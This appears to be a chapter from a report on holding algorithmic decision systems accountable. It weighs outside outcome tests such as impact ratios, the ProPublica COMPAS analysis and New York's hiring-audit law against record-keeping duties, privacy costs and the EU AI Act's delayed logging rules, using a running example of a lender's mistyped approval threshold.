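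A developer can keep good records of a model that makes bad decisions. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that one training dataset can produce both a hiring model that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. An auditor therefore can't tell from the data alone whether a model discriminates, and a description of the training procedure has the same weakness. But an auditor who can query the finished model can see how it treats any hypothetical applicant. Cen and colleagues compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part.

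Testing also relies less on the lender's honesty. A lender can leave a decision out of its log, but a tester who submits an application and records the answer has observed the system directly.

### A test that needs no training record

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the lender, which approves 300 of the women and 500 of the men. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one gives the impact ratio:

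impact ratio = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Under the four-fifths rule, American agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). This is a rule of thumb for hiring, not the legal definition of discrimination, but the arithmetic works equally well for loans. The lender would have had to approve 400 of the women to reach 0.8. Anyone with the four numbers can work this out without knowing which model the lender used, what data it was trained on or who approved it.

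A low ratio is a reason to investigate. If only ten women and ten men had applied, approving three women and five men would give the same 0.6, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 applicants, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the women may have had lower incomes or larger debts. An auditor could check by comparing women and men in similar circumstances, or by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in sex.

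Testing whether the lender's decisions are correct is harder, because the lender learns whether the people it approved repaid but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Explaining a refusal without opening the model

An explanation can help one person in a way that a ratio can't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. In general form:

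- with inputs v, the model returned score p
- with inputs v′, and everything else the same, it would have returned score p′

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The ideal explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, although several explanations describing different changes may be more useful.

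A program can search for such changes by altering Ms A's details and running the model again, so nobody has to follow the model's arithmetic. With invented figures, and the lender refusing anyone above 8 percent, the search might find:

| Change to Ms A's details | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | Refused |
| Income £3,000 higher | 7.8 | Approved |
| Card debt £2,000 lower | 7.9 | Approved |
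| No unpaid phone bill | 6.5 | Approved |

If the phone bill belongs to a stranger, Ms A will spot the mistake immediately, while an engineer checking the lender's hashes would have no reason to doubt the bill. This is a strong argument for giving people explanations at the time of the decision, which Wachter and colleagues recommend for approvals as well as refusals, even where the law doesn't require it. If Ms A has to wait until November for an explanation, the lender will need to have kept the March model and her March file to produce the table.

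The explanation describes the model and may be poor advice for Ms A. If she changes jobs to raise her income, she will have spent less time in her current job, and the model might refuse her for that. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing related facts together to keep the example realistic. The lender could also show her only the explanations that make it look reasonable.

A more serious problem is that every row of the table assumes the 8 percent threshold is correct. The committee approved 10 percent, and at that threshold Ms A would have passed without changing anything. Every row could be accurate, and she could still spend a year paying off her card because someone at the lender made a typing error.

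### COMPAS, tested from outside

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica tested it in 2016 without the cooperation of a court or regulator, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

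The reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. About 4 percent of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases. The reporters had at least two years of later history for 7,214 people, and they counted any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

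| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, told ProPublica that it disagreed with the analysis and defended the tool's accuracy. The last row of the table gives Northpointe some support, because Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at roughly the same rate.

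These findings are compatible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Let p be a group's reoffending rate, v the share of people scored higher risk who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders who get a higher-risk score. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Suppose COMPAS had worked equally well for both groups, with v at 61 percent and c at 63 percent. The formula gives false positive rates of 43 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, so most of the gap would remain. An outcome test can measure both kinds of fairness, but it gives a court no basis for choosing between them. It also can't correct for bias in the outcome data. ProPublica counted arrests, and if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the reoffending rates are skewed.

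ProPublica didn't have the formula, but the scores and later arrests were enough to establish how often the tool was wrong and about whom. Northpointe disclosed the basics of the formula, such as its use of education and employment, but kept the calculations secret, so ProPublica wrote that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Even this outside test depended on the sheriff's office having kept a record of every score.

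### A health-care algorithm, tested with internal data

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had much better access for *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health and costs.

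The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent. At that cutoff, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. Without this gap, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those put forward instead of 17.7 percent.

An outsider with the scores and the medical records could have found that disparity. But Obermeyer and colleagues also knew that the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Health care spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still rank sick Black patients too low. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the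 bias fell by 84 percent.

Knowing the target made it possible to explain the bias and repair it. The target is also the sort of fact that Kroll wants developers to record, because the hospital wanted to find sick patients and the algorithm was built to find expensive ones. The study didn't establish who had chosen cost as the target or whether anyone had raised doubts, which a forum would want to know before blaming anybody.

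### New York makes employers test

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires outcome testing of software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer using such software must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year, and must publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

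In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents as a job seeker would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool that the law covers or is ignoring the law. To settle that, an inspector would need records of how recruiters used the scores, much like the lender's record of what its underwriter did.

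Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits, some of them covering different jobs at the same company. In 53 percent, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. But 83 percent lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can greatly change the ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.8, while another 25 applicants don't state their sex. If all 25 are women and none advances, the women's rate is 40 out of 125 and the ratio falls to 0.64. If all 25 are women and all advance, the ratio rises to 1.04.

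Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed enough information and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is close to a worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

Some of the audits tested almost nothing. The law allows invented test data if an employer has too little real data, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how much came from the company that posted the audit. The audits were also hard to compare from year to year because, without a version number, nobody could tell whether the tool had changed. An outcome test needs at least enough of an audit trail to identify what was tested.

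The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law largely by responding to complaints. In testimony on another bill, DCWP said it had not received many and described an "education-first approach". The latest official review of its enforcement, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covered the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them never reached DCWP, which may help explain why it had so few complaints.

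DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A Washington Legal Foundation legal note still cited the audit's findings in August 2026. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement because DCWP has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

This is a poor result for compulsory outcome testing, but much of the fault lies with the law's scope and enforcement. A law requiring records would also fail if each employer could decide that it didn't apply and the regulator rarely checked.

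### How much an auditor should see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object to relying on tests from outside even when auditors do them well. They distinguish four levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Measuring errors and searching for failures |
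| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Searching for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | Studying how the model reaches its outputs, and retraining it to reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Tracing a fault to a decision the developer made |

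Their main argument is that nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box test can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. A developer who knows the test in advance can also correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that methods for explaining a decision from inputs and outputs often get causes wrong, and that someone who wants to mislead can exploit them. This is a problem for counterfactual explanations when people read them as statements about the world.

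The argument about the number of possible inputs is strongest for large language models, which accept any text. A credit model like credit-v7 presumably has a few dozen inputs, so a patient auditor could test most of the combinations that matter.

Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's computers, either on site or through remote access that doesn't let them copy the model. The auditors would be bound by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

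*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it produces concrete evidence about the particular system in use. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues want, which is for auditors to have more than the minimum when the stakes justify it. Cen and colleagues think black-box access is often "more than enough", but they concede that someone contesting a decision may want to trace the developer's choices, which aren't visible in the finished model.

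### Following X's code backwards

Researchers had already tested the social network X from outside. When X was still called Twitter, the company's own study found that its algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Such tests don't show which part of the system was responsible. Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) tried to find out how far the company's published code would help identify that part.

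The code runs to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the list of posts a user sees and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, setting aside old code that the current system never reaches. They also graded the parts by how much an outsider could inspect. The release contains everything for some parts, but for others it has only the logic without the settings, a request to a hidden service, or a name.

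They followed one imaginary reply, written by a paying user and scored for a reader who doesn't follow that user. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is fully visible. The model that predicts whether the reader will like or answer the reply is hidden. The code multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, but all 30 of the published weights are set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

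0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

Even these two numbers are defaults that X can override.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where they couldn't trace the system any further in the published code. One involves paying users, whose scores the 2023 code multiplied by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer does this, but it still passes the hidden model data on who has paid, so reading the code can't show whether paying helps, though an outcome test with matched accounts might. Bekavac and Mayer therefore want to combine the two methods, using the code to decide which records to demand and tests of the live system to see which parts matter.

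Their findings apply only to the released code, which may differ from what X runs. They also didn't examine a rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Still, many of the missing items are settings, which an audit trail like the lender's would contain. Someone who read all the lender's code would learn that the software compares each score with a threshold, but not that somebody had typed 8.

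### Whether a forum needs to know why

The disagreement is about what a forum has to find out. It can use outcome tests to detect that something is wrong, and records to help work out why and who made the choices behind it.

A supporter of outcome testing can reply that a regulator doesn't need to know why a lender's impact ratio is low. The regulator could fine any lender whose ratio stays below 0.8 without a good justification, and leave the lender to find the cause. The lender knows its own system best, and vague records would only make the problem more expensive to fix. This approach seems sensible for harms that a regulator can measure across thousands of people.

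A fix that satisfies a rule about outcomes can still miss the cause of the problem. The hospital could have satisfied a rule about race by adding points to Black patients' scores. But the algorithm would still have been designed to identify expensive patients, and would probably have kept missing sick people of any race who seldom saw a doctor.

The approach would do little for Ms A. The mistyped threshold could have cut approvals for women and men by the same proportion, leaving the impact ratio unchanged. Defaults among approved borrowers would probably have fallen, because the lender was refusing everyone who scored between 8 and 10 percent, so a test of its results might have shown an improvement. The committee's minutes show that the 8 was a mistake, and the lender can use the log of scores to find everyone else it refused because of it.

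## The costs and side effects of record-keeping

A log that would let a lender find everyone it wrongly refused also contains those people's incomes and debts, and a record of each underwriter's clicks. Some critics object that keeping such records changes the work being recorded. Others think record-keeping can become a substitute for accountability, because tidy files make an organisation look accountable even if nobody with any power reads them.

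### How recording changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues call the first effect "accountability capture". They borrow the idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" to describe how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it. Somebody has to divide an activity into steps that software can recognise, then get people to work in those steps. Chappidi and colleagues argue that the same happens when an organisation keeps records to satisfy a regulator, a court or its own auditors.

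Agre's version has five phases. Suppose the lender wants evidence that its underwriters really review the model's refusals.

| Phase | What the organisation does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Studies an activity and divides it into units | A consultant notes that underwriters open the file, read the score, decide and give a reason |
| Articulation | Decides how the units fit together | A review becomes "open file, confirm or overrule, pick one of eight reasons" |
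| Imposition | Gets people to work that way | Underwriters can't close the screen without picking a reason |
| Instrumentation | Installs the means of recording, and people adjust to it | Software logs the time of each click, and underwriters learn that quick reviews look bad |
| Elaboration | Stores, analyses and reuses the records | Managers rank underwriters by average review time and add a ninth reason to the menu |

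The adjustment in the fourth phase can make the log misleading. Underwriters who know that rapid confirmations look suspicious can open a file, wait a minute without reading it, and then confirm. This looks like a careful review in the log, even though none took place and all the hashes are correct.

The menu of eight reasons also loses information. An underwriter who phoned Ms A and learned that the unpaid bill belonged to a stranger would have no option for recording that. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a related worry in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Experts often see what matters in a case when outsiders can't, and they can't fully use that understanding if they must act only on reasons they can state publicly. An underwriter with twenty years' experience might drop a sound suspicion of fraud because none of the eight reasons fits it.

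Nguyen also accepts that experts working out of sight can cheat or act on their biases. In lending, this is probably the greater danger, because an underwriter can mistake a prejudice for a hunch. A free-text box for other reasons would preserve some of the underwriter's knowledge with little extra work.

Records are often also meant to change people's behaviour. Applicants benefit if underwriters start reading files because someone may check, but not if the underwriters change only what they log. The lender could test for this by adding a few files with obvious errors to the queue and counting how many the underwriters catch.

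### What 100 practitioners reported

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed professionals to look for these effects. They used Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, to screen 400 professionals with experience in software development. They invited those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take the full survey, until they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

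| What respondents said | Of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87 |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74 |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records to comply with law or regulation | 31 |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
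| The organisation found faults in its records | 16 |
| Reuse of the data was a concern | 18 |

Of the 58 who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. One said employees had become "more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". Others described colleagues who became depressed or worked less, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit. An append-only log works well against this because it would keep both changes, but it doesn't help with the underwriter's coffee break, where the false entry is the only one.

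The faults in the records included missing details, irrelevant material and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. Organisations usually find such faults only by looking for them, so some of the other 84 may never have checked.

The survey is good evidence that each of these things happens somewhere, but it is a poor guide to how often. The respondents chose to take part, reported on their own employers and may not have known all of their employers' practices. Even in a random sample, 23 people out of 100 would be consistent with a true figure of about 15 to 32 percent. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't establish that record-keeping caused the changes.

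Respondents could also describe in their own words what their organisations recorded as systems were built. Thirteen answers mentioned operation or use, nine mentioned design, and only one mentioned data sources. This suggests that few respondents thought of data sources as part of the record, which fits with their main reason for keeping records. That was to improve performance, and an engineer can make a model faster without knowing who gave permission for the data. But answering was optional and people write what first comes to mind, so the answers don't show that the other 99 organisations didn't know where their data came from.

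### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known critic of what he called the "audit society". Auditors usually can't watch an organisation do its work, so they check its controls and reports instead. Organisations therefore build controls and reports that auditors can check. In 1996 Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies to AI. Staff put their effort into whatever the auditor will look at, and the organisation can pass the audit while neglecting the purpose the controls were meant to serve.

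According to a summary of Power's research for REF, Britain's assessment of university research, risks that were easy to audit got more attention in risk management than difficult and complex ones. At the lender, an auditor can confirm in a minute that every hash in the trail matches. Deciding whether the analysts should have counted late payers as defaulters takes much longer, and the auditor may have to argue with the people paying for the audit.

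Software logs seem to have a similar bias. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 public GitHub projects whose developers had shown some interest in fairness, privacy, explanation or safety. Of 5,733 uses of special-purpose code for these aims, 89.3 percent concerned privacy and 2.1 percent concerned fairness. The developers commonly logged a model's accuracy, but not how it treated different groups. A commercial lender may do better or worse than these projects.

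An audit can meet a standard's requirements without achieving its aims, as a recent example from forensic science shows. American crime laboratories use software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. They must test the software before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for the tests. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five public reports of such tests. They could interpret all five as compliant, but the testing consistently fell short of the standard's aims.

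For instance, under the standard, a laboratory should restrict its use of the software according to the failures it finds. The reports did not describe errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims. Jin and colleagues put much of the blame on requirements to "address" or "consider" something, which laboratories can meet with little or no testing. Even so, the court in *U.S. v. Anderson* counted compliance in favour of letting a jury see the software's results.

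Five reports are too few to show how most laboratories behave, and the published reports may omit some of what a laboratory did. But other cases that Jin and colleagues cite suggest a remedy, which is to record limits that a judge can apply. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories had established in their own tests. The records affected these rulings because they included such limits.

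Jin and colleagues want standards that name who must do what, set minimum tests, and are written with help from people outside the laboratories. The lender could easily treat a duty to "consider fairness" as a formality and meet it with a statement of good intentions. That would be much harder if the lender had to compare approval rates for men and women every quarter and explain any ratio below 0.8 to the regulator.

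*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) analyses how an audit trail turns "primary traces", such as a ticked box or a logged click, into reports. A trace redescribes an action for some purpose, so it is never simply "what happened". People who produce traces every day come to treat the resulting figures as facts, even when they know how much the figures leave out. Power's original thesis hadn't explained how auditing keeps spreading, and *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) offers this model as an answer to its critics.

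The same process can make a value matter in practice. The lender might promise fair treatment for years with no effect, but once it reports approval rates by sex, its directors have a number to explain. Power therefore sees a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for values. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the benefits outweigh the risks.

Independent checks make it harder for audits to remain a ritual. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines audits of social media companies under the EU's Digital Services Act and argues that conventional audits struggle with systems whose behaviour keeps changing. It proposes strengthening those audits with external tests. Checkers also need data that the company hasn't doctored. *Access Denied* (2025) warns that organisations can manipulate data before sharing it with auditors, and calls for legal requirements on data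 integrity alongside better documentation.

### Seeing isn't controlling

A regulator could have a complete, accurate log and still not know what to do with it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) disputes the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then govern it. The paper lists ten limits of transparency, three of which matter most for the lender's records.

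Access to a system may not be enough to understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had full access to the design but couldn't say precisely where the problem was. An organisation can also hide something by disclosing too much. If the lender answered Ms A's complaint with 40,000 pages of logs, they would include the mistyped threshold, but it would be hard to find. And disclosure may change nothing if the organisation can endure the embarrassment. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, whose trade has so far survived calls for transparency.

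Their alternative is to examine how a system's people, code, data and institutions work together, rather than inspecting one part. This is a strong objection to treating the publication of a model's code as accountability. It is a weaker objection to the trail that Cobbe and colleagues recommend, which covers the committee, the vendor and the underwriter as well as the model. Kroll would add that the ombudsman can find out who typed 8 without understanding the model.

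The point about power is harder to answer, because better records would not address it. *Transparent to whom*, a 2018 article, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience". In Ms A's case, this would mean an ombudsman with staff who can read the log, the time to do so, and the authority to make the lender pay. The EU's AI Act also treats record-keeping and human oversight as separate duties. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that a log can support human oversight but doesn't satisfy the Act's requirement for it by itself.

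### What the logs hold about people

The lender has to keep a copy of every applicant's details, not just Ms A's, because it can't know who will complain. This creates a second collection of sensitive data, which a thief could steal and an analyst might use for other purposes.

The lender's analysts have already made this mistake once, when they used device counts that the fraud team had collected for another purpose. They could do the same with the log, because years of applications, scores and decisions would be attractive data for training credit-v11 or marketing loans. The legal rule on purpose limitation covers personal data in a log like any other personal data, but only 18 of the 100 respondents in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues saw reuse as a concern.

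Underwriters also have reason to worry, because a record of who confirmed which refusal shows when each of them started work, paused and slowed down. Chappidi and colleagues argue that such monitoring can be justified in high-stakes jobs, such as a pilot's, but that it puts people in low-paid or insecure work at particular risk. They suggest that organisations restrict their use of these records for monitoring staff. The lender could, for example, let managers open an underwriter's log to investigate a complaint but not to rank the team.

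People can also ask the lender to delete their data. Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" in several situations, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. It makes exceptions where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal duty or to deal with legal claims. If Ms A asked for erasure in May and the lender expected a dispute, the lender could probably keep what it needed to defend itself. It would have a weaker case for keeping the files of thousands of people who had never complained, unless a law required it to keep them for a set period.

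Organisations often mishandle erasure requests. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) counts 205 violations that regulators found in the GDPR's first five years, or about one every nine days. In 41 percent of the violations, the organisation had misjudged whether a request was valid. Erasure also takes more than deleting a row from a database, because copies may remain in caches, backups and logs.

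### Protecting people without losing the evidence

Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain fail its check, so the lender should keep personal data out of the chain. It can store Ms A's details in a separate file and record only the file's hash in the log. If it later deletes the file, the chain remains valid.

A plain hash doesn't always hide the data behind it. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within a day and look for a match. The lender can prevent this by logging a commitment instead, as in a zero-knowledge proof, and deleting the commitment's secret random number along with the file. That stops anyone from testing guesses against the commitment, but also from using it to check Ms A's details.

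The other protections also have a price in evidence:

| Protection | How it works | What a later investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The lender removes names or sensitive details before storing a record | The means to test whether those details affected the decision |
| Limited retention | It deletes records after a set time | Everything, if the complaint comes late |
| Destroying keys | It encrypts records and later destroys the key | Other records that depend on the same key |
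| Logged access | It records who opens the log and why | Nothing, but the lender now has another log about its staff |

Deleting data to protect people's privacy can make a system harder to audit. A British police force testing face recognition deleted the images of everyone its system didn't recognise, and Chappidi and colleagues note that this made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. To compare error rates for different groups, a tester also needs data on the people the system didn't flag. The lender would have the same problem if it deleted every applicant's sex, since nobody could then calculate the impact ratio from its records. It could instead store that column separately from the names and let only the auditor use it.

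A six-month limit on retention would have hurt Ms A, because she complained eight months after her refusal and the March copy of her bureau file would already have been destroyed. The lender could keep full records for as long as people can complain, then reduce them to the score, the threshold and the result. With those three fields, it could still count the refusals with scores between 8 and 10 percent, but it could not find the people and offer them a loan.

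Destroying keys is useful when copies of a record are spread over many machines, since all of them become unreadable at once. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, software calculates each event's key from a master key that covers a longer period. Anyone with the master key can recalculate an event's key after it is deleted, so the organisation has to destroy or re-encrypt the master key. Whether a regulator would accept this as erasure depends partly on what the remaining details reveal, and *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't claim that the method satisfies the GDPR.

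Recording who opens the log keeps the most evidence, but it only discourages misuse. A manager with permission can still read the log for the wrong reason, and this will go unnoticed unless someone checks the access records.

### What record-keeping costs

The available measurements concern computing more than money. Chappidi and colleagues report that logging a mobile app in detail can produce gigabytes of data in minutes. According to Sun and colleagues, deleting personal data immediately on request slowed two popular databases by up to 20 percent. Shaw's system saves each record before giving an answer, which also takes time. These studies didn't compare small firms with large ones, so the effect on small firms can only be estimated.

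Storage is probably a lender's smallest record-keeping cost. If a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and keeps 50 kilobytes about each, it needs 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But if an underwriter spends 30 seconds typing a reason for each decision, that takes 833 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

Setting up the system also takes time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for hiring software with at least fourteen questions on logging, which small companies have to answer as well as large ones. The questions cover how detailed the logs are, who can read or export them, whether logging slows the system down, and whether tampering triggers an alarm.

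If record-keeping takes a lender 200 hours regardless of how many applications it receives, that adds about 7 seconds to each of 100,000 applications. A lender with 1,000 applications would spend 12 minutes on each, which might be longer than the underwriter spends on the decision. These figures are invented, but any fixed workload will be a greater burden for a small firm. It could also lead small lenders to buy a finished system from a big vendor, which would then hold many of the records.

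That is a good reason to ask less of small firms, but not to exempt them, because losing a loan matters as much to the applicant whatever the size of the lender. Proportionality, one of the four tests proposed by Cobbe and colleagues, suggests starting with the records that are easy to make and hard to reconstruct. Recording who changed the threshold from 10 to 8, and why, would have taken about a minute. A small lender could keep the model version, the threshold, the applicant's input and the names of those who approved changes, and leave out the click-by-click log of its underwriters.

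## What laws require to be recorded and who may see it

Few laws require exactly the short list of records that would answer most of Ms A's complaint. Some require far more records of how a company built its model than of what the model did in her case, and some require records that she has no right to read. For each law, it helps to ask what an organisation must record, how long it must keep the record, and who can obtain it.

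### Documents and logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, sorts job applicants or helps decide welfare benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider. A lender that trains a model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so Ms A's lender would have both sets of duties.

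Before using credit-v7, the lender would have to write technical documentation that lets an authority check the system against the Act. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the design choices, the origin of the training data, how staff selected and cleaned the data, and test reports signed and dated by the responsible people. Article 10 also requires the lender's data practices to cover, among other things, the original purpose of collecting any personal data and the assumptions about what the data measure.

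Both would have been useful here. The lender would have had to address its assumption that a borrower thirty days late was a defaulter, and the fact that its fraud team had collected the device counts to catch identity thieves. But the list doesn't include who permitted the new use, so the documentation could support Mr B's complaint without settling it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified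 the result.

If a camera matched Ms A's face to a watchlist, the log would have to identify the people who checked the match. Article 12 doesn't require a log to identify the underwriter who confirmed the decision to refuse her credit, and it doesn't mention model versions or thresholds. The lender has to decide what level of traceability is "appropriate" for a credit model. A regulator could reasonably object to a log that omits the threshold, but it would have to argue that appropriate traceability requires one.

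Article 12 also doesn't require anyone to record why a threshold changed. Another article requires providers to have written procedures for managing changes to the system, which might lead them to record the reason. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar weakness among deployers, who tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight when they need to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, and what happened when the system went wrong.

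Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out, and so must providers. Three years after a recruitment tool's launch, an investigator might find its technical documentation but no logs of the people it rejected in the first year. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep their logs with the documents that financial law requires, which may mean a longer period, while data protection law may require a shorter one.

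Authorities can obtain most of this material. A provider must hand over its documentation and any logs it controls when an authority makes a reasoned request. The national body that enforces the Act can also demand the training data and, if other checks are exhausted or insufficient, the source code. An equality agency investigating discrimination can get the documents through that enforcement body. Ms A can't demand any of this material under these articles.

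### A delay of sixteen months

Almost none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start for credit models on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, moved the date to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses affected. For AI that forms part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

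The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Keeping the old date would have raised costs, which the EU's legislators thought unjustified. The law firm Cooley adds that companies would have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks.

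The lack of a European standard is a fair reason to postpone the formal assessment of a complicated system, but a weaker reason to postpone all record-keeping, since the lender can save a model's version number without one. The lender does have some excuse for waiting, because a log designed now might not fit the eventual standard.

If the lender puts a model into use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the lender significantly changes its design after that date. A lender that replaces its model every few months would probably come under the rules soon, but one that keeps an old model running might not. If an older system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not its design changes. A person whose benefit claim goes through such a system could wait four years longer for the rules to apply than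 the Act first seemed to provide.

The 2026 regulation also lets smaller companies submit the technical documentation on a simplified form. This option now extends to firms somewhat above the usual limit for small and medium-sized businesses.

A new provision, which already applies, lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must document who had access, record why other data wouldn't have worked, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The deletion requirement protects privacy, but it may prevent a later auditor from repeating the test, even though they can read about it.

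### What the GDPR already requires

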